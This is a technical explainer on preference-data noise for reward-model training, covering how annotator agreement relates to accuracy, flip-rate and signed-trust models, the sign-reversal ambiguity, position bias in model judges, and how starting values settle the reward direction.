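### What agreement rates imply about accuracy

Most preference datasets report how often annotators agree, not how accurate they are. If two annotators have the same accuracy a, then c = J², and an agreement rate g implies

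a = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% gives a J of 0.68 and an accuracy of 84%. The implied accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because two labels disagree when only one of them is wrong. The square root again has two signs, so an accuracy of 16% would produce the same agreement.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The table converts their agreement rate, and the agreement rates from the early project on summaries, into estimates of annotator accuracy.

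| Comparisons | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 56% | 67% |
| Summaries, hardest comparisons | 65% | 77% |
| Summaries, easiest comparisons | 80% | 89% |

The formula applies only to questions with two possible answers. MultiPref annotators could also call a pair a tie, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts who labeled each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Putting 49.9% agreement into the formula would require the square root of a negative number. With three equally common answers, though, two people guessing at random would agree only a third of the time. *TaP* (2025) also allowed ties and still found nearly 80% agreement among its annotators on 300 pairs, so agreement varies widely between projects.

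Even with two answers, the implied accuracy is too high if some pairs are much closer than others. Suppose annotators are 98% accurate on half the pairs and the other half are so close that everybody guesses. They agree on 96% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, or 73% overall. The formula gives an accuracy of 84%, but their true average is 74%.

This happens because agreement depends on the average of J² over pairs, and the square root of that average is never smaller than the average J. If annotators are at least as good as chance on every pair, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy between 73% and 84%. Adding a third annotator does not remove the bias. If the closeness of a pair reduces every annotator's J by the same factor, the three-way formula inflates all the estimates equally, and only the ranking of annotators is right.

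Some evidence confirms that people agree more on clear pairs. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own strong preferences more reliably than their slight ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared replies that language models wrote in the role of a dementia patient's caregiver. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 over all 400 pairs but 0.78 when one of the two models was clearly better.

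Close pairs are harder to predict from information other than the labels. *STATe-of-Thoughts* grouped its arguments by the gap in scores from a language model, and human agreement was 58% for small gaps, 52% for medium gaps and 58% for large ones. Jha grouped MultiPref pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' about half the time at every level. The difference in model quality is only a rough measure of closeness, because a good model and a poor one can write similar answers to an easy question.

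Agreement figures also depend on which pairs and labels a dataset keeps. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. Its agreement rate would therefore overstate the annotators' accuracy. The same paper found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. For those pairs, the formula may count differences in taste as errors.

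### Dawid-Skene on preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., July 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses EM to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and each pair's most probable class (A is better, B is better, or tie). It then discards the pairs classified as ties and trains the language model on the rest.

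RGPO also gives more training weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. For each pair, it leaves out tie votes, weights the rest by annotator reliability, and measures how evenly they split. Unanimous pairs get the largest weight and evenly split pairs the smallest.

An annotator's reliability score is the average of three probabilities: answering correctly when A is better, when B is better and when the pair is a tie. These are the diagonal entries of the annotator's confusion matrix. The mean score is 0.646 for MultiPref's 227 annotators and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. Most MultiPref scores lie between 0.5 and 0.8, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the annotators are better than random.

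They are further above chance than that comparison suggests, because chance on this scale is 1/3. An annotator who ignores the responses gives each answer with the same probability whatever the true class, so the three diagonal entries add up to 1 and average 1/3. The score of 0.646 is therefore 47% of the way from chance to perfect. With two classes, this is equivalent to a J of 0.47 and an accuracy of 73%. The lowest HelpSteer2 score, 0.479, is still well above chance even though it is below 0.5.

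The scores do not test the assumption that annotators are better than chance, because a solution with "A is better" and "B is better" exchanged would fit the labels equally well. Huang and colleagues do not say in the paper or its appendix how they initialize EM. The algorithm evidently reached the solution that agrees with most annotators, since the scores are high and, in the published examples, the estimated preference matches the annotators' choice whenever they were unanimous. Starting from the majority vote would probably lead to this solution.

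The estimates for individual annotators are also based on little data. MultiPref has 41,844 labels, about 184 per annotator, and two annotators share only 2.4 pairs on average. That is far too few for the three-way formula, although EM can combine indirect overlaps. Huang and colleagues attribute scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators who labeled very few pairs.

HelpSteer2 has a more basic problem, because its release does not identify annotators. Huang and colleagues use each label's position in the list instead, treating all the first labels as one annotator's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on for six positions. They argue that the positions are informative because reliability scores range from 0.479 to 0.699 and some positions have systematically higher ratings or larger differences between responses. But *Diverging Preferences* describes three to five annotators per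 pair, so the later positions are empty for many pairs. The later positions' scores may therefore differ because they cover different pairs, and each position may mix the work of many people.

RGPO's labels differ from those of an unweighted vote mainly in the number of ties. The share of ties rises from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two language models, two datasets and three training methods (direct preference optimization, or DPO, and two variants of it). RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate in all 12 combinations on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. It also raised the win rate in 10 of the 12 on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts.

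The table shows what each part of RGPO contributed to training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with DPO. The confidence filter is a simpler alternative that removes labels whose annotators said they were unsure or guessing.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Unweighted vote with confidence filter | 36.1% | 45.2% |
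| RGPO's weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and RGPO's weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid-Skene labels, but on Arena-Hard those labels alone do hardly better than the confidence filter. Across six values of a setting that controls how sharply the weights favor agreement, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% with no clear trend, so differences of about a point may be noise.

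It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO classifies more pairs as ties than the unweighted vote does, so it removes 1,753 more MultiPref pairs and leaves 19% fewer for training. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO also shortens training by 19% and attribute this to its focus on high-quality labels, but the smaller dataset alone would explain it. The confidence filter is a weak comparison because it removes only 4% of individual labels. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most disagreement regardless of who labeled them.

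## The same reversal in a reward model

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so developers can't measure agreement between annotators. They can instead add an error rate to the reward model and estimate it together with the rewards, much as medical statisticians estimate a test's error rates together with the effect of age or smoking. This approach still has the label-switching problem, so even unlimited data can determine the size of J but not its sign.

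### A flip rate and its mirror image

Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and careless clicks then reverse a fraction ε of their choices at random. Write Δ for the reward gap r_A − r_B. A label for A comes either from a choice of A that survives or from a choice of B that a click reverses:

P = (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)

The true label in this model is the choice the annotator meant to record, which need not be the response with the higher reward.

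The algebra is simpler with q = 2P − 1, the share of labels for A minus the share for B. Since 2σ(Δ) − 1 equals tanh(Δ/2), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1,

q = J · tanh(Δ/2), with J = 1 − 2ε

With a gap of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, J is 0.6 and q is 0.6 × 0.462 = 0.277, so A gets 63.9% of the labels. It would get 73.1% without flips.

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the sign of every reward and the sign of J leaves q the same for every pair. For example, a gap of −1 and a flip rate of 80% also give A 63.9% of the labels. This is global reversal, the form that label switching takes in a reward model. More pairs don't rule it out, because the reversal applies to all of them. The model's structure doesn't rule it out either, because the last layer of a reward model is usually linear. Reversing the signs of that layer's weights produces exactly −r, and the usual penalty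 on large weights doesn't change.

Standard training avoids this problem by setting ε to 0, and so J to 1. If J is really 0.6, a standard fit to many labels on the pair above gives a gap of 0.57 instead of 1, too small but in the right direction. If J is really −0.6, the fit gives −0.57 and matches the labels equally well. Getting the direction right requires only that J be positive, which is a much weaker assumption than J = 1. With a single flip rate for everyone, assuming that labels are better than chance on average is the same as assuming it for each annotator or each pair.

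The two solutions lead to opposite behaviour. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) shows that the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under π_ref times exp(r/τ). If π_ref makes three responses equally likely, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With the rewards reversed, the worst response gets 67%. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robot reward learning, where equally likely fits can produce policies that pursue opposite goals.

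The table matches the parts of this model to those of the medical one.

| | Medical test | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden true label | Sick or healthy | The response the annotator meant to mark |
| Observed label | Test result | Recorded choice |
| Covariates | Facts about a person | Differences between the two responses' text features |
| Coefficients | Effect of each fact on the risk | Weight of each feature in the reward |
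| Intercept | β₀, estimated from the data | Zero, since equal rewards mean equal chances |
| Prevalence | σ(β₀ + βx) | σ(Δ) |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity | One flip rate, so both equal 1 − ε |
| Mirror image | Coefficients change sign; Se becomes 1 − Sp and Sp becomes 1 − Se | Rewards change sign; ε becomes 1 − ε |

Duan and colleagues needed four distinct values of a single covariate to identify their parameters up to the mirror image. The preference model has no intercept and only one error rate, so two feature differences between responses are enough, provided that the feature affects preferences and the differences are nonzero and unequal in absolute value.

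### What the order of presentation reveals

A single flip rate treats both responses alike, but annotators may favour whichever comes first. To allow for this, let the true label be 1 when the annotator's intended choice, free of any pull from position, is the response shown first, and let sensitivity and specificity differ. If p is the probability that A is the true choice, the probability of marking the first response is

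- Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p) when A comes first
- Se · (1 − p) + (1 − Sp) · p when B comes first

Adding the two removes p and leaves 1 + Se − Sp, so the sum measures position bias without gold labels or any knowledge of which response is better. Subtracting the second from the first gives J · (2p − 1), which is q again, so J still cannot be separated from the reward gap.

The annotator from the first table of definitions has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On a pair with a gap of 1, this annotator marks the first response 73.86% of the time when A comes first and 46.14% of the time when B does. These two rates add up to 1.2, which equals 1 + Se − Sp, so Se − Sp is 0.2. The difference between them is 0.277, the same value that a symmetric flip rate of 20% produces.

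Developers don't need to show every pair twice. If they shuffle the order, half the sum is the overall share of labels that go to the response shown first, which is 60% for this annotator. But they need to record the order, which is lost in a dataset that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" responses.

Shuffling also makes accuracy above 50% equivalent to positive J, but it can't show whether either is true, because Se − Sp is the same in the mirror image.

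Position bias limits how large J can be. Se and Sp both lie between 0 and 1, so J cannot exceed 1 − |Se − Sp| or fall below the negative of that. Some language models used as judges are biased enough for this limit to matter. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports first-choice rates for 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92.3% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose it 10.9% of the time in another. If each text comes first equally often, a rate of 92.3% means that Se − Sp is 0.846 and J is at most 0.154, so the judge can be right no more than 58% of the time, whatever counts as the right answer.

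Researchers often report a different statistic, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same position in both orders. It can mislead, because a judge that guesses at random will pick the same position twice on half the pairs without favouring either one. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% for four judges that had to choose a winner, and even the 53% could in principle come from guessing alone. Counting the two positions separately is more informative. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges picked the first position in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second on 4.2%. Leaving ties aside, the difference of 10.8 points estimates Se − Sp.

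Ignoring the order of the replies can badly inflate accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that scored 94.9% in a test where the preferred reply always came first. On 75.8% of the pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders, so most of the score reflected position. An earlier check missed this because it relied on the correlation between the scores in the two orders, which was −0.94. A constant bonus for coming first doesn't affect that correlation. Averaging the scores from the two orders reveals the bonus, because the part that depends on the replies largely cancels.

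These results are for models and don't show how biased human annotators are. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that people tend to choose the left or first option. Its method, factorBT, assumes that a worker sometimes compares the items properly and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as position. The annotator above fits this description if they compare the responses properly 60% of the time and otherwise have a 75% chance of picking the first one.

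In factorBT, the share of proper comparisons equals J when position is the only irrelevant feature. A share can't be negative, so the method rules out the mirror image. An older method, CrowdBT, allows for reversed workers by giving each worker a separate flip rate, but it has no term for position. Bugakova and colleagues point out that CrowdBT treats position-biased workers' answers as random, with a flip rate near 50%, and so gets no information from them.

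They tested the methods on 13,856 judgements by 624 workers about which of two texts was harder to read. They then added simulated workers who always chose the first text, up to one for each real worker. Only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate method on the real workers' judgements alone, which they take as evidence of position bias among those workers. In another test, where half the simulated workers always chose the first page of search results and half always favoured one search engine, CrowdBT was more stable than factorBT. Swapping positions also cannot expose a bias towards one search engine, because the bias follows that engine's results to either position.

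### Estimating J from three responses

The reward gap cannot be separated from the flip rate using labels on only one pair of responses. A third response to the same prompt makes this possible, because the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3.

The addition formula for tanh is

tanh(a + b) = (tanh a + tanh b) / (1 + tanh a · tanh b)

Let a and b be half the gaps between neighbouring responses. Then tanh a is q₁₂/J, tanh b is q₂₃/J, and tanh(a + b) is q₁₃/J. Substituting these gives

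q₁₃ · (1 + q₁₂ · q₂₃ / J²) = q₁₂ + q₂₃

and solving for J²,

J² = q₁₂ · q₂₃ · q₁₃ / (q₁₂ + q₂₃ − q₁₃)

Suppose both neighbouring gaps are 1 and the flip rate is 20%. Then q₁₂ and q₂₃ are 0.277 and q₁₃ is 0.457. The numerator is 0.0351 and the denominator is 0.0976, so J² is 0.36 and J is 0.6 or −0.6. The two solutions give rewards in opposite orders. If either neighbouring gap is zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and J can take a range of values.

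The formula works because flips and small gaps change the curve's shape differently. If no labels were flipped, a q of 0.277 would mean a gap of 0.57 between neighbours and 1.14 between responses 1 and 3, so response 1 would beat response 3 in 75.7% of labels. With the 20% flip rate, it wins 72.8%, and this difference of about three percentage points is the only evidence of flips.

Measuring such a small difference takes a lot of labels. An estimate of q from n labels has a standard error of √((1 − q²)/n), so the denominator's standard error in this example is about 1.62/√n. Reducing this to a third of the denominator's value requires about 2,500 labels on each of the three pairs. The estimated denominator is then unlikely to be negative, and the formula normally gives no answer when it is. Even with these 7,500 labels, an estimated flip rate of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval of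 roughly 12% to 28%.

The required number depends mostly on the size of the gaps. The flip rate is 20% in every row of the table.

| Gap between neighbours | q₁₂ and q₂₃ | q₁₃ | Denominator | Labels needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.228 | 0.009 | About 330,000 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.457 | 0.098 | About 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.578 | 0.336 | About 180 |

For small gaps, the denominator shrinks with the cube of the gap, so halving the gaps multiplies the required labels by about 64. Clear comparisons are far more useful for estimating the flip rate, because flips are easiest to see where annotators would otherwise almost all agree. For estimating rewards, however, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the reward gap. A dataset designed for training a reward model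 may therefore be poorly suited to estimating its flip rate.

No public dataset has close to 2,500 labels on one pair; MultiPref has four per pair. A reward model can combine information from thousands of different pairs, which makes estimation more practical, but the estimate of J then depends on the model predicting reward gaps accurately for pairs it has barely been trained on.

### Free constants and free scales

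The medical model has an intercept, which fixes how common the disease is at a given covariate value. Comparisons, by contrast, determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant is harmless within a prompt because it multiplies every response's weight exp(r/τ) by the same factor, which cancels when the policy's probabilities are made to add up to 1. But if a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which response is better.

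Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, mainly because the reward gaps would be larger on average and the labels more accurate. Such comparisons would also link the prompts' constants, leaving one for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. The larger gaps would also make flips easier to detect, if annotators can sensibly compare answers to different questions.

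Scale is a more serious ambiguity. Random flips are only one way for an annotator to be unreliable. Another is to have trouble telling similar responses apart, which a multiplier α on the reward gap can represent:

P = σ(α · Δ)

An α of 0 gives random labels, and a very large α gives labels that almost always favour the higher-reward response. A negative α reverses the preferences. Hosseini and colleagues present this formula alongside the flipping one and note that ordinary Bradley-Terry training is the case where α is 1 for everyone.

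The labels depend only on the product α · Δ, so doubling α and halving every reward leaves them unchanged, as does multiplying both by −1. In the flipping model, the data leave only the sign of J undetermined, but in the scaling model they determine nothing about α except whether it is zero. Knox and colleagues similarly observe that changing the Boltzmann temperature, a common way to describe how random choices are, has the same effect as rescaling the reward.

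Sun and colleagues give an example in which two responses to a prompt have rewards drawn from a normal distribution. Annotators pick the higher-reward response 67.5% of the time if their ability, α, times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 77.8% of the time if the product is 2. Doubling α has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation, so you can't tell from the accuracy of the labels which of the two has changed.

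The two kinds of unreliability look similar on close pairs but very different on clear ones. The table uses a flip rate of 20% and an α of 0.57, chosen so that the two models match at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Share preferring the better response, with flips | Share preferring it, with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 90.7% |
| 6 | 79.9% | 96.8% |

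With flips, a fifth of the labels are wrong even on the most obvious comparisons, whereas errors from scaling disappear as the gap grows. Real annotators probably make both kinds of error, which gives q = J · tanh(αΔ/2). The size of J can still be estimated from the level at which the curve flattens, so an analyst can hope to learn how often people slip. The analyst can't learn how well they discriminate between responses, because α can't be separated from the scale of the rewards.

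Different groups of annotators can produce the same flip rate. If half the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the other half guess at random, the combined labels have the same distribution as if everyone followed the model but had 25% of their labels flipped at random. Telling these cases apart requires annotator identities or repeated labels.

Scale also becomes ambiguous when a model estimates how noisy each response's reward is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gives every response a mean reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this only by fixing the size of the noise in advance. The paper's list of ambiguities doesn't include global reversal because the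 formula has no parameter for reversed labels, and a standard deviation can't be negative.

They fix the scale by also asking whether each response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If 84% of judgements put a response above a threshold of 0 and 50% put it above a threshold of 1, its mean reward must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. In their experiments, these extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the accuracy of those sources limited the accuracy of the scale.

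### The estimate depends on the logistic curve

The three-response formula uses the curve's shape to separate flips from small gaps, so it works only if the assumed curve is correct. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model follows if the differences between annotators' personal biases have a logistic distribution. If the differences are normally distributed, the Thurstone model follows instead, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. They say the logistic version is preferred because it fits empirical data better and is mathematically convenient.

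The table shows the answers the logistic formula would give with unlimited labels if the noise actually had another distribution. Each neighbouring gap is half a unit of noise, where a unit is one standard deviation for the normal distribution and the scale parameter for the Cauchy. The Cauchy distribution produces extreme values much more often than the normal or logistic.

| True flip rate | Estimate if the noise is logistic | Estimate if the noise is normal | Estimate if the noise is Cauchy |
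|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −5% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 29% |

Normal noise can almost completely hide a 5% flip rate, and Cauchy noise can make it look as if 15% of labels were flipped when none were. Apart from the impossible estimate of −5%, the fit shows no sign of these errors, because three parameters can match three label frequencies exactly. Four responses would allow a check, since they form six pairs and have only four unknowns, but the check would again depend on differences of a few percentage points.

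Some researchers avoid the problem by not assuming a curve. Kallus allows any increasing function to link reward gaps to preference probabilities. If enough different triples of responses can occur in the data, the rewards are still identifiable up to a constant for each prompt and a positive scale, which is enough to find the best policy for a fixed KL budget. The flip rate is no longer identifiable, because its effect can't be distinguished from the shape of the unknown curve. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a method that uses majority vote to estimate only which of two outcomes has the higher reward, on the grounds that recovering the full reward without the link function is difficult or impossible.

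These methods drop the logistic curve but keep the assumption about direction. Kallus requires the curve to rise with the reward gap, and a majority vote finds the better outcome only if most votes favour it. Sun and colleagues ask only that the learned rewards have the right order, but they still assume that labels are correct at least half the time at every reward gap. This condition applies to each pair, so it is stricter than requiring J to be positive on average.

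*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) applied the flip-rate model to labels from real experts. Researchers looked at diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals and marked the crystal with the flatter band, a feature associated with unusual electronic behaviour. The training data had 3,504 labels on 2,953 comparisons, so most comparisons had only one label. Okabe and colleagues fitted a reward model to four fifths of the comparisons at a time and estimated the flip rate on the rest, because a model that has memorised its training labels makes them seem less noisy than they are.

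They excluded flip rates above 50%, which fixes the sign of J in advance. Their prior also favoured low rates, with a mean of 10%, and another prior kept the scale of the rewards from growing without limit. The estimated flip rate was 5.0%, with a 95% credible interval of 0.8% to 9.2%. The interval was computed as if the fitted rewards were correct, so it omits their uncertainty.

The test of the method used 2,714 comparisons labelled by a numerical score for flatness, with a known share of the labels reversed. It compared two ways of calculating the reward gaps: the exact difference between the fitted rewards, and an approximation that researchers commonly use with image and crystal generators.

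| Labels reversed | Estimate with exact gaps | Estimate with approximate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

The exact gaps give reasonable estimates, although the last is almost eight points too high. The test is easier than the real task in one respect, because a fixed score always produces the same result for the same comparison. Experts can also be inconsistent when two options are close, and the method has to distinguish that inconsistency from flips.

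The approximate gaps add about 20 points at every level, even though the labels are the same. On the experts' labels, they would have given an estimated flip rate of 20.0% instead of 5.0%. Okabe and colleagues argue that the experts use a criterion the numerical score misses, partly because 21% of the votes disagree with the score and flips are too rare to explain this. With the approximate gaps, flips could have explained nearly all of the disagreement. The researchers also have evidence for a shared criterion that doesn't depend on the estimated flip rate, from ten experts who judged the same 200 pairs.

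## Learning the reward and each annotator's reliability together

Some preference datasets, such as PRISM, have only one label per pair but record who gave it. Developers can use these identities to estimate each annotator's reliability while they fit the rewards. If an annotator's choices contradict the fitted rewards about half the time, developers can ignore them, and if they do so almost every time, developers can reverse the choices and train on them. But developers have only the fitted rewards to check annotators against, so if those rewards rank responses in the wrong order, they will mistake reliable annotators for reversed ones and vice versa.

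### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced CrowdBT. It gives annotator k a probability η_k of reporting the label that the Bradley-Terry model generates:

P_k(A preferred) = η_k · σ(Δ) + (1 − η_k) · σ(−Δ)

Δ is again the reward gap r_A − r_B. This is the flip-rate model with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_k, for each annotator, so J_k = 2η_k − 1. As before, the true label is a random Bradley-Terry choice, so it is not always the higher-reward response.

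The other family gives each annotator their own value of the multiplier α, called signed trust:

P_k(A preferred) = σ(α_k · Δ)

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, generalize this formula, which is the logistic case, to other noise distributions. They derive negative trust by imagining an adversary who scores each item C − r instead of r, for some constant C. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap only changes sign, which a negative α can represent.

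The table compares the two models. The last two columns give the share of labels that favor the higher-reward response.

| Annotator | η in CrowdBT | Signed trust α | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bradley-Terry | 1 | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly reversed | 0.2 | −0.57 | 36% | 21% in CrowdBT, 9% with signed trust |
| Fully reversed | 0 | −1 | 27% | 2% |
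| Unusually consistent | None | 3 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Both models can learn from an annotator who is reliably wrong. In CrowdBT, a label for B from someone with η = 0 has the same effect as a label for A from someone with η = 1. In the signed trust model, negative trust reverses the gradient, and so the direction in which training adjusts the rewards. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and an annotator with a trust of −1 marks B, the update widens A's lead, whereas the same label from an annotator with a trust of 1 would narrow it.

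For annotators between these extremes, the models differ in the same way as random flips and scaling do. The choice between them may matter little in practice. Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators with positive trusts of various sizes, generating the labels from their own model. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. CrowdBT's scores were within about 0.02 of their method's in every setting. Modeling reliability at all made a much bigger difference. With three very consistent annotators, six poor ones and plenty of comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry scored 0.88 and both reliability models scored 0.96.

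Theory also supports weighting annotators unequally. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when annotators' abilities differ, the signed-trust model estimates scores more precisely in large samples than a model that treats everyone alike. However, the paper requires every trust to be positive, which rules out reversed annotators and global reversal.

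### What shared pairs determine

With one annotator, the labels can't separate α from the scale of the rewards. With several, they can reveal how the annotators' trusts compare. Hosseini and colleagues prove a theorem about this for TriTrust-PBRL, their method for learning robot rewards from several annotators. It has two conditions:

- **Connected responses.** Draw a line between two responses if any annotator with nonzero trust has compared them. The lines must connect every response to every other, directly or through intermediate ones.
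- **Connected annotators.** Draw a line between two annotators with nonzero trust if both have labeled the same pair and its two responses have different rewards. These lines must connect all such annotators.

If both conditions hold, any two solutions that give the labels the same probabilities are related by

R′ = a · R + b and α′_k = α_k / a

for some constant b and some nonzero constant a. TriTrust-PBRL rescales the trusts so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. This leaves only a = 1 and a = −1, and the second is global reversal.

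The proof uses the fact that annotator k's label frequencies on a pair determine the product α_k · Δ. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 label the same pair and choose A with probabilities 73% and 27%. The products are then 1 and −1. Since the reward gap is the same for both annotators, their trusts must be equal in size and opposite in sign. In the same way, a chain of shared pairs fixes every trust relative to every other. Dividing the products by the trusts gives the reward gaps up to one common factor, and adding the gaps gives the rewards.

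Language-model data usually fail the first condition, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Only the last step of the proof uses that condition, so without it the gaps are still determined up to a common factor. Each prompt gets its own additive constant, but this does little harm because the constant cancels out of the trained policy's probabilities.

Failing the second condition is more serious. Suppose annotator 1 labels only A against B, annotator 2 labels only B against C, and each prefers the first of the two 73% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit these labels if both trusts are 1. Rewards of 1, 0 and 1 fit them equally well if annotator 2's trust is −1 instead. So we can't even tell from the labels whether the two annotators agree. PRISM fails this condition because each prompt has only one annotator. MultiPref has the necessary overlap because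 every pair has four annotations.

Shared pairs are sufficient for comparing two annotators' trust, but not always necessary. Suppose annotator 1 labels A against B and B against C, while annotator 2 labels only A against C. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so annotator 1's labels normally determine it up to a scale factor. Annotator 2's labels on A and C then determine their trust relative to annotator 1's.

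A reward model can extend this reasoning to annotators who judged entirely different responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of text features, and each annotator's pairs are varied enough, annotator k's labels determine the weight vector multiplied by α_k. Comparing these scaled vectors gives the annotators' relative trusts. But this works only if the same weights apply to everyone's pairs. A very flexible neural network could learn the correct preferences on one annotator's pairs and reversed preferences on another's. Hosseini and colleagues therefore say that sharing a network links the annotators during training but doesn't prove that their trusts are identifiable.

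### How the starting values choose the sign

Even with enough overlap, the labels alone can't determine which of the two global solutions to use. TriTrust-PBRL selects one through its starting values. It initially sets the last layer of the reward network to zero, so that all rewards are equal, and gives every annotator the same positive trust.

When all rewards are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance for each response in every pair. Each label then raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, regardless of who gave the label, so the first training step is in effect a majority vote. Suppose three annotators have a trust of 1, a fourth has a trust of −1, all label equally often, and the reward gaps are 1. About 62% of the labels favor the better response, so the first step moves the rewards in the right direction. If three of the four annotators have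 a trust of −1 instead, only 38% of the labels favor the better response, and the first step moves the rewards in the wrong direction.

Later steps reinforce the first. An annotator's trust rises when their labels agree with the current rewards and falls when they don't. Once the rewards lean towards the majority's ranking, the dissenters' trust falls below zero, and the model starts reversing their labels, which then support that ranking too.

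The starting values thus assume that the average label is better than chance. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, but that may not be enough, because one strongly reversed annotator can outweigh two weakly reliable ones, as with the sum of the J's. Annotators who label more pairs also have more influence on the vote. Jin and colleagues avoid this by averaging each annotator's labels before combining them, so that every annotator counts equally.

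They acknowledge that starting with equal scores and a trust of 1 for every annotator implicitly assumes a trustworthy majority. They also prove that if their algorithm starts close enough to the true scores and trusts, it converges to them, up to sampling error. Such a start already has the right sign, so the theorem does not help determine the sign.

Chen and colleagues recommend starting CrowdBT with η = 1 for every annotator, as long as the annotators do better on average than guessing. They tested this on 100 simulated annotators who gave 4,000 labels on pairs drawn from 100 objects. The table shows the share of all object pairs that each method ranked correctly. For the last column, they set each annotator's starting η to that annotator's accuracy on five gold pairs.

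| Average η | Bradley-Terry, equal weights | CrowdBT, starting at η = 1 | CrowdBT, starting from gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

CrowdBT amplifies the overall lean of the labels, whether right or wrong. In the third row, the simulated crowd seems to have leaned very slightly the right way, since equal weighting ranked 54.2% of pairs correctly. CrowdBT raised this to 84.9%. In the fourth row, the labels leaned the wrong way, and CrowdBT made the ranking even worse. The gold pairs fixed this without any change to the model or the other labels.

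If no gold pairs are available, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold when more than ten annotators have labeled it and at least 90% of them agree. This could help identify careless annotators, but it can't protect against a majority that reverses its labels, because the majority chooses the gold labels.

### Tests of the majority rule

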